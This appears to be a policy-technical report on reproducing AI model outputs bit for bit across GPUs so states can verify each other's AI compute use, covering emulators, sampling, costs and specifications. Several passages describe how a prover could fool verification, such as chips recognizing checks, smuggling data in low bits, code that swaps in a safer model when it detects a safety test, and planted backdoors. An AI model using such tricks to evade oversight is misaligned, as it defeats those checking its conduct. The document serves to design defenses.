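*Hawkeye* doesn't cover attention and leaves the emulation of a whole model for later work. One of its examples also suggests that an auditor would have to know which kernel ran, although the paper says that knowing the GPU is enough. The sum 65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001 came to 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100. By the published rules, both chips should return 0 if they add all four products in one block, because 0.001 is too small to keep at the scale set by 65,504. The A100's answer probably came from a kernel that canceled the large numbers before it added the small ones.

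### From one multiplication to a whole model

Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote an emulator in C and Python for the whole forward pass of Qwen3-4B. It runs entirely on a CPU.

The emulator starts from the matrix-unit rules worked out by Khattak and Mikaitis and by Xie and colleagues. A profile for each chip sets the block size and the number of bits kept. For each dot product, the emulator adds the blocks in the same order as the GPU's kernel. The order matters even though the additions inside a block are exact, because the running total can set the scale for the next block. Once the total is large, small products lose more bits than they would have earlier. The emulator also rounds to BF16 wherever the GPU writes a result to memory in BF16.

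Special functions need a different method, since Nvidia publishes only a limit on their error. Cankaya fed every possible 32-bit input to the chip's exponential, reciprocal and reciprocal square root circuits and stored the outputs in lookup tables. Someone needs the chip to fill these tables, but the verifier can then use them without it.

Xie and Su have since replaced such tables with formulas. To compute 2ˣ, for example, the chip divides the range between two whole numbers into 64 segments and approximates the function in each with a quadratic:

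c₀ + c₁x + c₂x²

Here x is the position within the segment. The coefficients for eight functions take up less than 10 kilobytes, whereas full tables would take about 128 gigabytes. The square was the difficult part because the chip leaves out some of the smallest partial products when it computes x², and the formula has to leave out the same ones. Xie and Su then compared the formulas with an A100, an RTX 4060 and a Blackwell workstation GPU on all 4.3 billion possible inputs, using the same coefficients for all three, and found no mismatch. They did not test an H100, so a verifier would still need to run the same check on one.

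The emulator also has to follow the compiled code around the exponential circuit, because that code can change a program's answer even when the circuit is the same. For example, if a programmer asks for exponentials that keep subnormal results, the code from Nvidia's compiler halves any input below −126, computes the exponential and squares the result.

Attention took the most work. FlashAttention-2 reads the text in blocks and keeps a running total of the attention weights, measured against the highest score so far. When a later block contains a higher score, the kernel scales down everything it has already added. For example, if the highest score rises from 3 to 5, it multiplies the old total by 2³⁻⁵, or a quarter. The emulator repeats each of these steps with the chip's exponential and fuses the rescaling with the next addition, as the compiler does. It also starts each new matrix multiplication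 from the running output, because the starting value affects the alignment.

The last component is a catalog of Nvidia's kernel choices. CUTLASS, an Nvidia library of matrix kernels, lets a programmer select the kernel, but PyTorch normally uses cuBLAS, a closed library that selects one automatically. Cankaya used a cuBLAS query function to find which kernel it would select for each matrix shape, and stored the results. Cataloging the shapes for one model takes minutes, and a catalog of hundreds of thousands of shapes takes up only megabytes. The kernels in the catalog sum numbers in one of four patterns, which the emulator can reproduce.

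### How well the emulator matched

In the feed-forward block, the emulator matched CUTLASS bit for bit on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. An 8,000-token test on the A100 compared about 370 million numbers from seven stages of the block. In the attention test, also run on an A100, 71 million numbers matched.

Matching cuBLAS is the more useful result, because ordinary users run cuBLAS. With the catalog, the emulator matched it on the A100 and L40S at 100, 250, 1,000 and 4,000 tokens. On the H100, the emulator matched at the three longer lengths, but at 100 tokens it got 37.9 percent of the numbers wrong in the feed-forward block's last multiplication. For that multiplication, cuBLAS used a kernel from nvjet, a proprietary family whose order of addition Cankaya had not worked out.

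The exact match on the L40 covers only one library and is weak evidence of a match with another. On this chip, cuBLAS and CUTLASS disagreed on 37.6 percent of the numbers in that same multiplication at 8,000 tokens, and the published results don't include a test of the catalog there.

The strongest test ran all 36 blocks of Qwen3-4B in series, along with the steps before and after them. On an A100, with texts of 32 and 250 tokens, no number differed. Qwen3-4B still appears to be the only full model anyone has emulated bit for bit across a GPU's floating-point matrix units. According to MIRI, the paper won a best paper award at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML 2026.

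### What the prover has to record

A verifier can reproduce a result only if the prover has recorded what Cankaya lists: the chip model, the weights, the division of work among chips, the software versions and the batch size. The prover has to log the division of work separately for reading prompts and for generating text. The software includes the CUDA toolkit, PyTorch, the attention software, any quantization library and any custom kernels. Only the batch size changes while the system runs, so the prover has to log it at every forward pass. If the software mixes prompts and generation in one pass, the prover also has to log which requests were at which stage and how long each text was. The list covers only what affects rounding, so the prover has to record the temperature and the random draws as well.

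If the prover misstates one of these facts and the difference affects the bits, the hash won't match. Cankaya therefore describes rounding errors as a fingerprint of the hardware and software. However, *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI*, an earlier post about the experiments, reports that running other work on the same GPU at the same time did not change the results. A matching hash supports the prover's account of a request, but it can't show that the chip did nothing else.

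A successful emulator also weakens the fingerprint as evidence of which chip was used. If a CPU can reproduce an A100's output bits, a prover could produce an A100's hash without an A100. Emulating every request would be extremely slow, so this is more of a concern for a few selected records than for a whole data center.

### How many records to check

The verifier doesn't have to repeat everything. Suppose a share p of the prover's records is false and the verifier checks k records at random. Each check misses with probability 1 − p, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

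P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.001 and k = 3,200, the chance that every check misses is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 0.04, so the verifier catches the prover with probability of about 0.96. The total number of records doesn't matter, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

| Share of records that are false | 320 checks | 3,200 checks | 32,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
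| 0.1% | 27% | 96% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 27% | 96% |

Sampling is a good defense against a prover who cheats on a fixed share of a large workload, but it can easily miss one who needs to hide only a few requests.

The calculation also assumes that the verifier draws each record independently. Cankaya's cost estimate is based on 3,200 records from 50 batches of 64 requests. If the prover concentrated its cheating in one batch out of every thousand, 50 randomly chosen batches would include a false one only about 5 percent of the time. The verifier can avoid this by picking each of the 3,200 requests from a different batch. That shouldn't add much computation, because the emulator needs the number of other requests in the batch but not their contents.

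### How many processors the verifier needs

Running a language model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. Cankaya assumes a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and requests of 6,000 tokens, close to the average on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Checking 3,200 of them takes

2 × 100 billion × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

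Spread over a day, this is 44 trillion operations per second. A large server processor, AMD's EPYC 9965, has a peak speed of 27 trillion. Three of these processors running at 60 percent of peak would be enough.

In Cankaya's most demanding case, the verifier checks 32,000 requests a day, each 100,000 tokens long. Cankaya estimates that this would take about 275 processors, but that assumes they run at peak speed. At 60 percent of peak, the rate used in the smaller case, it would take about 460. The formula also leaves out the multiplications inside attention that compare tokens with each other, which can make up most of the work for texts that long.

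Cankaya then allows for at least ten times as many processors, because emulating a chip takes more work than ordinary arithmetic. This brings the total to roughly 30 for the smaller sample and 4,600 for the larger one. Even the larger number is small compared with a big data center, but the tenfold allowance is an estimate, and the only published speed, *Hawkeye*'s 2.7 billion or so operations per second, is much slower than this allowance assumes. At that speed, the smaller sample would need around 16,000 Apple M4 Pro processors.

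Better code should close much of this gap, which also reflects the M4 Pro having far fewer cores than the EPYC. *Hawkeye* suggests moving its simulators to GPUs and using integer arithmetic. Exact integer operations give the same result on any vendor's chip, so a verifier could in principle use whatever accelerators it already has. The compute required will remain uncertain by a factor of several hundred until someone measures an optimized emulator on a full model.

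### How far to trust a match

The evidence for emulators comes from samples of inputs, except for the special functions, which can be checked completely. A sample can miss a rare rule, as the repeated revisions to the AMD model showed. Khattak and colleagues correct a width in the *MMA-Sim* paper. They also contradict an older finding that the MI100 keeps only three extra bits during alignment, since their tests show no limit on the number of extra bits.

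The same caution applies to the 370 million matching numbers on the A100. If each is treated as an independent random test, the formula that Khattak and colleagues use gives an upper bound of about 1 in 27 million on the true error rate. Running Qwen3-4B on a 6,000-token text produces about 14 billion such numbers, and a single wrong bit can change the hash. Real errors may well be much rarer than this bound, but the tests so far can't establish that.

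One possible source of error is that Cankaya's emulator computes fused multiply-adds in FP64 and then rounds to FP32, so each result is rounded twice. If the first rounding lands exactly halfway between two FP32 numbers, the second can go the wrong way. Unless the code guards against this, it might happen about once in a billion operations, too rarely for most tests to detect.

The verifier's own machines can also produce different results. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) used llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, to quantize the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on x86 and ARM processors. With default compiler settings, the files differed for three of the four formats tested. Preventing the compiler from fusing multiplications with additions made them identical. An emulator compiled without this precaution could have the same problem, and two honest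 verifiers would then get different hashes.

If the two sides keep enough data to repeat a disputed request, they can check for a false alarm before either makes an accusation. They can compare intermediate tensors, find the first one that differs and run that step on a real chip. If the emulator is wrong, they can then correct it, but they would need continued access to the hardware.

### Closed kernels, updates and larger models

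Cankaya regards the nvjet kernels as an edge case because the problem disappears in longer texts. The problem may matter more when a model generates text, because the matrices then have only one row per request and may be as small as those of a short prompt even on a busy server. The published emulator tests all process a text in a single pass, so none covers token-by-token generation, where the batch size also affects the bits most. Researchers could probably recover nvjet's order of addition with the same kind of tests that revealed the matrix units' rules.

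Each software update may also require changes to the emulator. PyTorch's method of summing squares in a normalization layer and cuBLAS's choice of kernels have both changed between versions. The emulator's attention model follows version 2.8.3 of FlashAttention-2. The tests compared the emulator with Hugging Face's Transformers library, not with vLLM, which is more common on busy servers. A prover could make the task much easier by keeping the same software versions for long periods, but it would miss improvements in speed.

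Most leading models are mixtures of experts, which send each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks. Cankaya has not emulated one, but has read the code of a Qwen model of this type and found no new kind of arithmetic. The step that chooses the experts uses a matrix multiplication, exponentials and a sort, and each expert is an ordinary feed-forward block. The Transformers version adds the experts' outputs in a fixed order. vLLM combines these steps in a single kernel, and someone would still have to work out the order in which it adds them.

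The models also have to be deterministic. Several mixture-of-experts models were deterministic, even with texts of about 120,000 tokens. Kimi-K2-Thinking, which has 4-bit integer weights, was not, because the kernel that unpacked its weights used atomic additions, whose result can depend on the order in which threads finish. No emulator can predict that order, so the prover would have to replace the kernel.

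Training is even harder to emulate. FlashAttention-3, a newer attention kernel, uses atomic additions in parts of its gradient code, though an option forces a fixed order. The emulator would also need to model the kernels that compute gradients and the sums across many chips. Nobody appears to have published such an emulation, even of one training step.

### AMD, Ascend and TPU

No published work appears to emulate a full language model on an AMD GPU, an Ascend or a TPU.

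AMD's chips are the closest to being simulated. Khattak and colleagues provide models of three generations of AMD's matrix units, and Cankaya expects the method to carry over. Someone would still have to tabulate AMD's special functions, catalog the kernels in its libraries and trace what its compiler fuses. The existing MATLAB code is also far too slow. It took about 13 minutes to compute a million short sums, and at that rate multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices would take more than a month. The researchers plan to rewrite it in C.

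Simulating the Ascend would have to begin with its Cube unit, because no one has published a bit-level description of it. As a result, a state with only Nvidia chips could not yet start checking work done on an Ascend, though one with only Ascend chips could already start checking work done on an A100.

Simulators of Google's TPU exist, but they do not reproduce its results bit for bit. *SCALE-Sim TPU* (2026), for example, models the 128 by 128 grid of multipliers in a TPU v4's matrix unit (MXU) and predicts how long a matrix multiplication will take. A bit-exact emulator would need the MXU's rounding rules and would have to follow the TPU compiler's decisions about how to divide each multiplication and where to keep extra precision.

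## What two rival states would have to agree on

How much two states have to settle before a rerun is possible depends on which of two cases they are in.

In the first case, the two states adopt a model in advance and can choose its arithmetic. The model might be for a shared safety test, or one that an agreement allows both to deploy. They can specify a fixed sequence of standard operations, or whole-number arithmetic, in the agreement, and each state then runs the model on its own chips.

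In the second case, one state checks work that the other has already done with ordinary software. The verifier has to accept whatever arithmetic the prover's chips and libraries used, and can predict the result exactly only by emulating them. The states still have to agree beforehand that the prover will keep the input, the settings and a hash of the result. If a small detail such as the batch size were missing, the verifier could emulate every plausible value and check whether any of them gives the recorded hash. If the prover kept only the text, the verifier has to allow a tolerance instead of requiring an exact match.

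| Method | Model agreed in advance | Work already done with ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence of standard operations | Suitable | Can't reproduce the original run, which used other operations |
| Whole-number arithmetic | Suitable, and can use the matrix units | Suitable only if the prover's model already ran this way |
| Emulation | Possible but rarely worth the trouble | The only exact method |
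| Tolerance | Fallback | Fallback where no emulator exists |

### The argument for rerunning on unlike chips

The case for exact reruns across vendors rests on five premises:

1. Each side trusts only chips that it controls.
2. Both sides' chips can produce the same bits.
3. Each side can check its own implementation of the shared arithmetic.
4. The cost is bearable.
5. When two results differ, the parties can tell a breach from a fault.

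If the first premise is false, the states can use identical chips and most of the difficulty disappears. If any of the others is false, they need a tolerance for differences between outputs or some other kind of evidence.

### Trusting only one's own chips

Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that they know of no way to image the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it, or to prove that two chips are identical. Taking dozens of chips apart therefore doesn't show that the rest are free of sabotage. Even destructive inspection may miss sabotage. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, cites a demonstration that changed only the chemical doping of the silicon, which is nearly impossible to see with an electron microscope.

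A verifier could run the check on a chip it doesn't trust by buying the prover's model of chip and disconnecting it from every network. This would guard against leaks but not against false answers. A chip built by the prover's side could in principle recognize a check and return the hash that the verifier expects. The verifier could catch this by repeating the work on a chip built by its own side, but the two chips would then have to produce identical outputs, which is the original problem of reproducibility across vendors.

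The rerun also needs the prover's weights and its users' text, which the prover won't send abroad. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes partial reruns in a data center that both sides trust. It rates this as moderately feasible, with one to five years of development, and calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

Cankaya's design is meant to work without shared trust. Each side installs its own computers in an isolated room inside the prover's facility. Both sets repeat the computation from the same records and compare their verdicts, and nothing leaves the room unless the verdicts agree. Glass fiber splitters, simple enough for both sides to inspect, let each party watch what the other's machines send. If the two sets use different vendors' chips and compare exact results, an ordinary rounding difference would look like a disagreement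 and block the verdict. The design therefore depends on the second premise, unless both sides run an emulator in whole-number arithmetic or accept a tolerance.

A reader of the draft's forum version, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, pointed out that the states would at least need to trust the way they track chips. A prover could otherwise do its forbidden work in an undeclared data center, and no rerun could detect it because the work would never have entered the records. The reply accepts this point and leaves the problem to be solved politically.

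The chip market is making the first premise harder to avoid. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had used such data centers to run on Nvidia chips without importing them. DeepSeek says Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model (TechNode, December 2026). Unemployment Labs traced the earlier V4 models' training to Nvidia chips, so one family of models may already depend on Nvidia for training and Huawei for serving.

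Whole-model emulation has so far worked only for Nvidia chips, so agreeing on the arithmetic in advance is currently the only exact option that could work in both directions.

### Getting the same bits

The policy reports disagree about how hard this is. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are the most optimistic. They list six obstacles to repeating a model's output exactly and conclude that "relatively straightforward methods" can remove each one:

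| Obstacle | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Deliberate randomness | Record the seeds and share them |
| Models that choose experts according to the whole batch | Rerun whole batches |
| Rounding that depends on the order of addition | Use whole numbers, or fully deterministic infrastructure |
| Overflow that depends on the order of addition | Let totals wrap around instead of clipping them |
| Different rounding procedures | Agree on one, which takes small edits to the few functions that divide |
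| Hardware errors | Repeat the computation, and use memory that corrects errors |

The second obstacle is that a request's result can depend on the content of other requests in its batch. This never happened in Cankaya's experiments, but it can in some mixture-of-experts models, where those requests compete for experts. For such a model, the prover would have to keep the entire batch, not just its size.

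Harack and colleagues warn that a prover could smuggle data out in the last bits of floating-point numbers, because a verifier would mistake those bits for noise. Exact replication would expose the smuggling, but they say only that such replication might be possible and "may also be difficult".

Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between runs for which the two states choose the arithmetic together and runs already done with ordinary software. The prover has to choose all of the remedies for rounding and overflow before it runs the model. In the first case the states can adopt them, and the optimistic view is mostly right, although converting a model to whole numbers takes more work than "small edits" suggests. In the second case it is too late to apply them.

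If two states agreed only to use "deterministic" software, their outputs could still differ when they used different chips. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service whose kernels add numbers in a fixed pattern. Its outputs matched in every test on different machines with the same GPU model, and also when the number of GPUs changed, but none matched between an A100 and an H100.

Like Karvonen and colleagues, *TAO* (2025) favors tolerance-based checks where the hardware varies. It argues that fixing the schedule of operations slows computation and limits the choice of chips. This objection is sound for a market where many companies serve the same model in their own ways. But two governments that agree on one model can impose far more uniformity than a customer can impose on a cloud provider.

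The more serious objection is that no published work shows a full language model producing the same bits on an Nvidia GPU and an Ascend. The encryption work on the Ascend 910B3 is good evidence that its INT8 sums are reproducible, but the functions between the matrix multiplications and the newer Ascend 950 remain untested. A trial could settle much of this in weeks, and any agreement should wait for its result.

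### What the shared specification would contain

If each side is to write its own program, both need the same written description to build from. It would have to settle every item on the checklist for two vendors, with the function tables written out in full, and also:

- the hash of the file that holds the weights
- the rule that turns text into tokens
- the width of every whole-number accumulator and the treatment of overflow
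- the order in which a tensor's numbers go into the hash

The two states would also have to agree on the order in which to hash a tensor's elements. Chips arrange matrices in memory in different ways, so identical tensors can give different hashes if each side hashes its memory as it stands.

Whole-number arithmetic needs the same care. Suppose a step halves −5 and discards the remainder. Shifting the bits one place to the right gives −3 on practically every processor, because the shift rounds down. Integer division in the programming language C gives −2, because it rounds toward zero. If the specification were only "divide by two", two programs could both follow it correctly and produce outputs with different hashes.

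To catch such mistakes, the specification would include test inputs for each operation and for the whole model, with the expected hash after every layer. The repeated corrections to the models of AMD's chips showed that random inputs alone are a poor test, so the set should include ties, overflows, negative zeros and sums on which vendors are known to differ. Khattak and Mikaitis add a new targeted test whenever they find a mismatch, and a shared test set could grow in the same way. In the 1980s, programmers used a similar test program called Paranoia to check whether computers followed IEEE 754. A later version for programmable chips found that Altera's chips rounded division differently from Xilinx's.

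Karim's tritify is a small example of such a package. Its tests compare each whole-number operation with a floating-point reference, and one command runs a matrix multiplication and prints a hash that should be the same on any machine. Karim discloses that a company, Pelloran, sells services built on the engine, so outsiders have a reason to run the tests themselves.

For open models, *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) suggests that a neutral body rerun published systems and post the hashes. Developers would either name the exact hardware they used or supply replacement libraries that remove the differences. Two rivals could use such a body for the test inputs, which aren't secret, and share the hashes of real work only with each other.

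One side could hide a trap in the specification by proposing a function table with a few altered entries that change the model's behavior on chosen inputs. Each side should therefore recompute every table from its formula. This is easy for tables with 256 or 65,536 entries, and feasible even for all 4.3 billion FP32 inputs. The weights are much harder to check because no formula determines them. Exact arithmetic lets the two sides prove that they run the same model, but not that the model is free of backdoors introduced in training.

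### What the standards fix

Existing standards cover only part of what the two states would have to agree on. IEEE 754 specifies the results of single arithmetic operations. Its operations for sums and dot products of whole lists are optional, and it lets each system add the terms in any order. It recommends correctly rounded exponentials and sines but doesn't require them.

The Open Compute Project's specifications define what each bit pattern means in its 8-bit and smaller formats, and how a block of numbers shares a scale. Khattak and Mikaitis point out that the specifications don't standardize the arithmetic. Two chips can decode the same MXFP4 weights correctly and still compute different dot products, because each chip's designers choose the internal precision and the order of addition.

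IEEE P3109 is a project to standardize arithmetic on the short formats used in machine learning. Unlike the Open Compute formats, its drafts also define the results of individual operations, including how to round and what to do when a result is too large. Two states that used it could write a shorter specification, but they would still have to agree on the order in which to add the terms of a 4,096-term sum and the points at which the model switches to a shorter format.

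A standard that specified the whole matrix instruction would solve more of the problem than either project, but vendors have little reason to want one. It would freeze a part of the chip that Nvidia has repeatedly widened and AMD has redesigned in every generation. Chips already in use would also not comply.

### Who pays, and how much

Reproducible arithmetic slows everything the prover runs. Emulation costs far more per request, but the verifier pays it only on the sample. If ordinary software needs N chips and reproducible arithmetic is s times slower, the prover needs

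(s − 1) × N

extra chips. If the verifier checks a share f of the work, and emulating it takes e times as much processor time as running it did, the verifier needs

e × f × N

processors. For an example, take a prover as busy as OpenRouter, which handles about 2 trillion tokens a day according to Cankaya. Assume 100 billion active parameters per token and H100s that reach 40 percent of a peak of 1,000 trillion operations per second. The daily work is 4 × 10²³ operations, so N is about 11,600. A sample of 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each is about a hundred-thousandth of it.

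| Method | Extra H100s for the prover | Processors for the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed floating-point sequence, 12.2 times slower | about 130,000 | 1 or 2 H100s, or similar chips |
| Mostly INT8, 6.8 times slower | about 67,000 | 1 H100 |
| Better reproducible kernels, 20 percent slower (hypothetical) | about 2,300 | 1 H100 |
| Emulation at *Hawkeye*'s measured speed | none | about 16,000 Apple M4 Pros |
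| Emulation with Cankaya's tenfold allowance | none | about 30 large server processors |

The first two slowdowns come from Gensyn's training tests on one server, and text generation should slow down less. The gap is still large. If an M4 Pro counts the same as an H100, which overstates emulation's compute because the M4 Pro is a much smaller chip, today's unoptimized emulator uses less compute than any reproducible arithmetic that slows the prover by a factor of more than about 2.4. If the prover's workload grows tenfold and the sample doesn't grow, the emulator also needs no more compute, whereas the compute the prover spends on slow arithmetic grows with the workload.

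Cankaya suggests that verification should cost less than 10 percent of what the monitored hardware costs, and ideally less than 1 percent. Even the hypothetical 20 percent slowdown would exceed that limit if it applied to a state's entire workload. Emulation would easily meet the limit if the untested tenfold allowance is realistic.

For small jobs, the comparison reverses and favors reproducible arithmetic. If the two states ran an agreed safety test of 100,000 answers, each 6,000 tokens long, on the same model, ordinary software would take about 83 H100-hours and the slowest method in the table about 1,000. A state with thousands of chips could easily spare that time, and it would avoid building an emulator for a foreign chip. It therefore makes sense to use reproducible arithmetic for tests and other small, important jobs, and emulation for samples of everyday traffic, wherever an emulator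 exists.

If the states tested a model with one kind of arithmetic and deployed it with another, the deployed version would sometimes write different text, so an exact match on the test wouldn't guarantee an exact match in everyday use. Average behavior should be close if the deployed weights are the same, but if the test used a version converted to INT8, the states would have to check how much the conversion changed the model's behavior.

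### Telling a fault from a breach

A failed hash comparison doesn't show what caused the mismatch, which could be a false report, a bug in either program, a mistake in the recorded settings or a flipped bit in memory. *EigenAI* reports that flipped bits in faulty memory made its supposedly deterministic system give varying results until its developers made sure that error correction was switched on.

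Such errors are rare. Baker and colleagues cite a 2011 study that found up to one temporary memory error per billion device-hours and a 2015 study that found up to thirty. These figures are old and cover only memory. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models is more relevant. It attributes six interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100s to silent data corruption, in which a chip gives a wrong result without reporting an error. That is about one per 3.5 million GPU-hours, or nine times the higher memory figure, counting only the cases that engineers noticed.

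At Meta's rate, the 11,600 chips in the example would have one silent error every 13 days. The verifier checks only about one request in 100,000, so it would almost never see one of these errors. Even if each error spoiled a full batch of 64 requests, a spoiled request would turn up in the sample only about once every 60 years. If engineers had missed 99 percent of the errors, one would turn up about every seven months.

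A permanently defective chip is more troublesome. If one of the 11,600 chips corrupted everything it ran, and each request ran on a single chip, a day's sample of 3,200 requests would have about a 24 percent chance of including at least one from that chip. The verifier would probably notice within a week. But the mismatches would all come from one machine, and the prover could offer that machine for inspection.

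The low rate of random hardware errors is one of the best arguments for exact comparison. At 3,200 checks a day, a tolerance test with a 1 percent false-positive rate would raise 32 false alarms daily, and a cheater could pass off violations as more of the same. With exact arithmetic, a prover that blamed two mismatches in a month on cosmic rays would be hard to believe.

Bugs are likely to cause more false alarms than physics, especially in the first months. The two sides could work through a mismatch in a fixed order:

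1. The prover repeats the job on another of its own chips. If the result now matches the verifier's, the original run had a fault, or the record was false.
2. If the prover's second result matches its original record instead, the two sides compare hashes layer by layer and find the first tensor that differs.
3. They isolate one differing number and recompute it on simple processors. With whole numbers, this is a few thousand multiplications and additions that any laptop can do, so there is little left to dispute.
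4. If the specification allows both answers, they correct it and add the case to the test inputs.

The first outcome is the hardest, because a brief fault and a false record can leave the same trace. A tolerance check can help, since one flipped bit usually leaves most of a tensor's earlier history intact, while another model or a changed prompt tends to alter it from the beginning. The parties can also count faults. Cankaya proposes agreeing on a limit in advance, with an investigation once a side exceeds it. The limit has to bind the verifier too, because it could make its machines fail on purpose, and each deliberate failure could leak one bit of the prover's secrets.

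Governments also need to decide who sees what during an investigation. Comparing layers exposes more of the model than comparing one hash, and a verifier could raise alarms on weak evidence to learn more about the model. Cankaya calls for disclosure in agreed stages that must end in a finding of either error or malice, but does not specify the stages.

### A declaration can reproduce perfectly and still mislead

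A rerun shows that the declared program gives the declared result. Baker and colleagues call this faithfulness and distinguish it from uniqueness, meaning that the prover could not practically have produced the declaration without doing the declared work. Bitwise agreement is very strong evidence of faithfulness but much weaker evidence of uniqueness.

A prover could submit "training" code that copies finished weights hidden in the training data into the model. Every rerun would give the right hash. A program could also switch to a safer model whenever a question looks like a safety test, and the rerun would switch too. Or the prover could declare the same job twice, run it once and use the spare chip time for something else.

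The states would therefore have to agree on checks against forgery as well as on arithmetic. Baker and colleagues suggest inspecting the code, limiting duplicate jobs, requiring intermediate results to match, and accounting for the chips' total running time with power meters or similar sensors. For training, they also suggest using starting weights and a data order that the verifier can confirm are random, so that the prover can't choose them to fit a result it already has. They acknowledge that it is unclear which combination of these checks would rule out every forgery.
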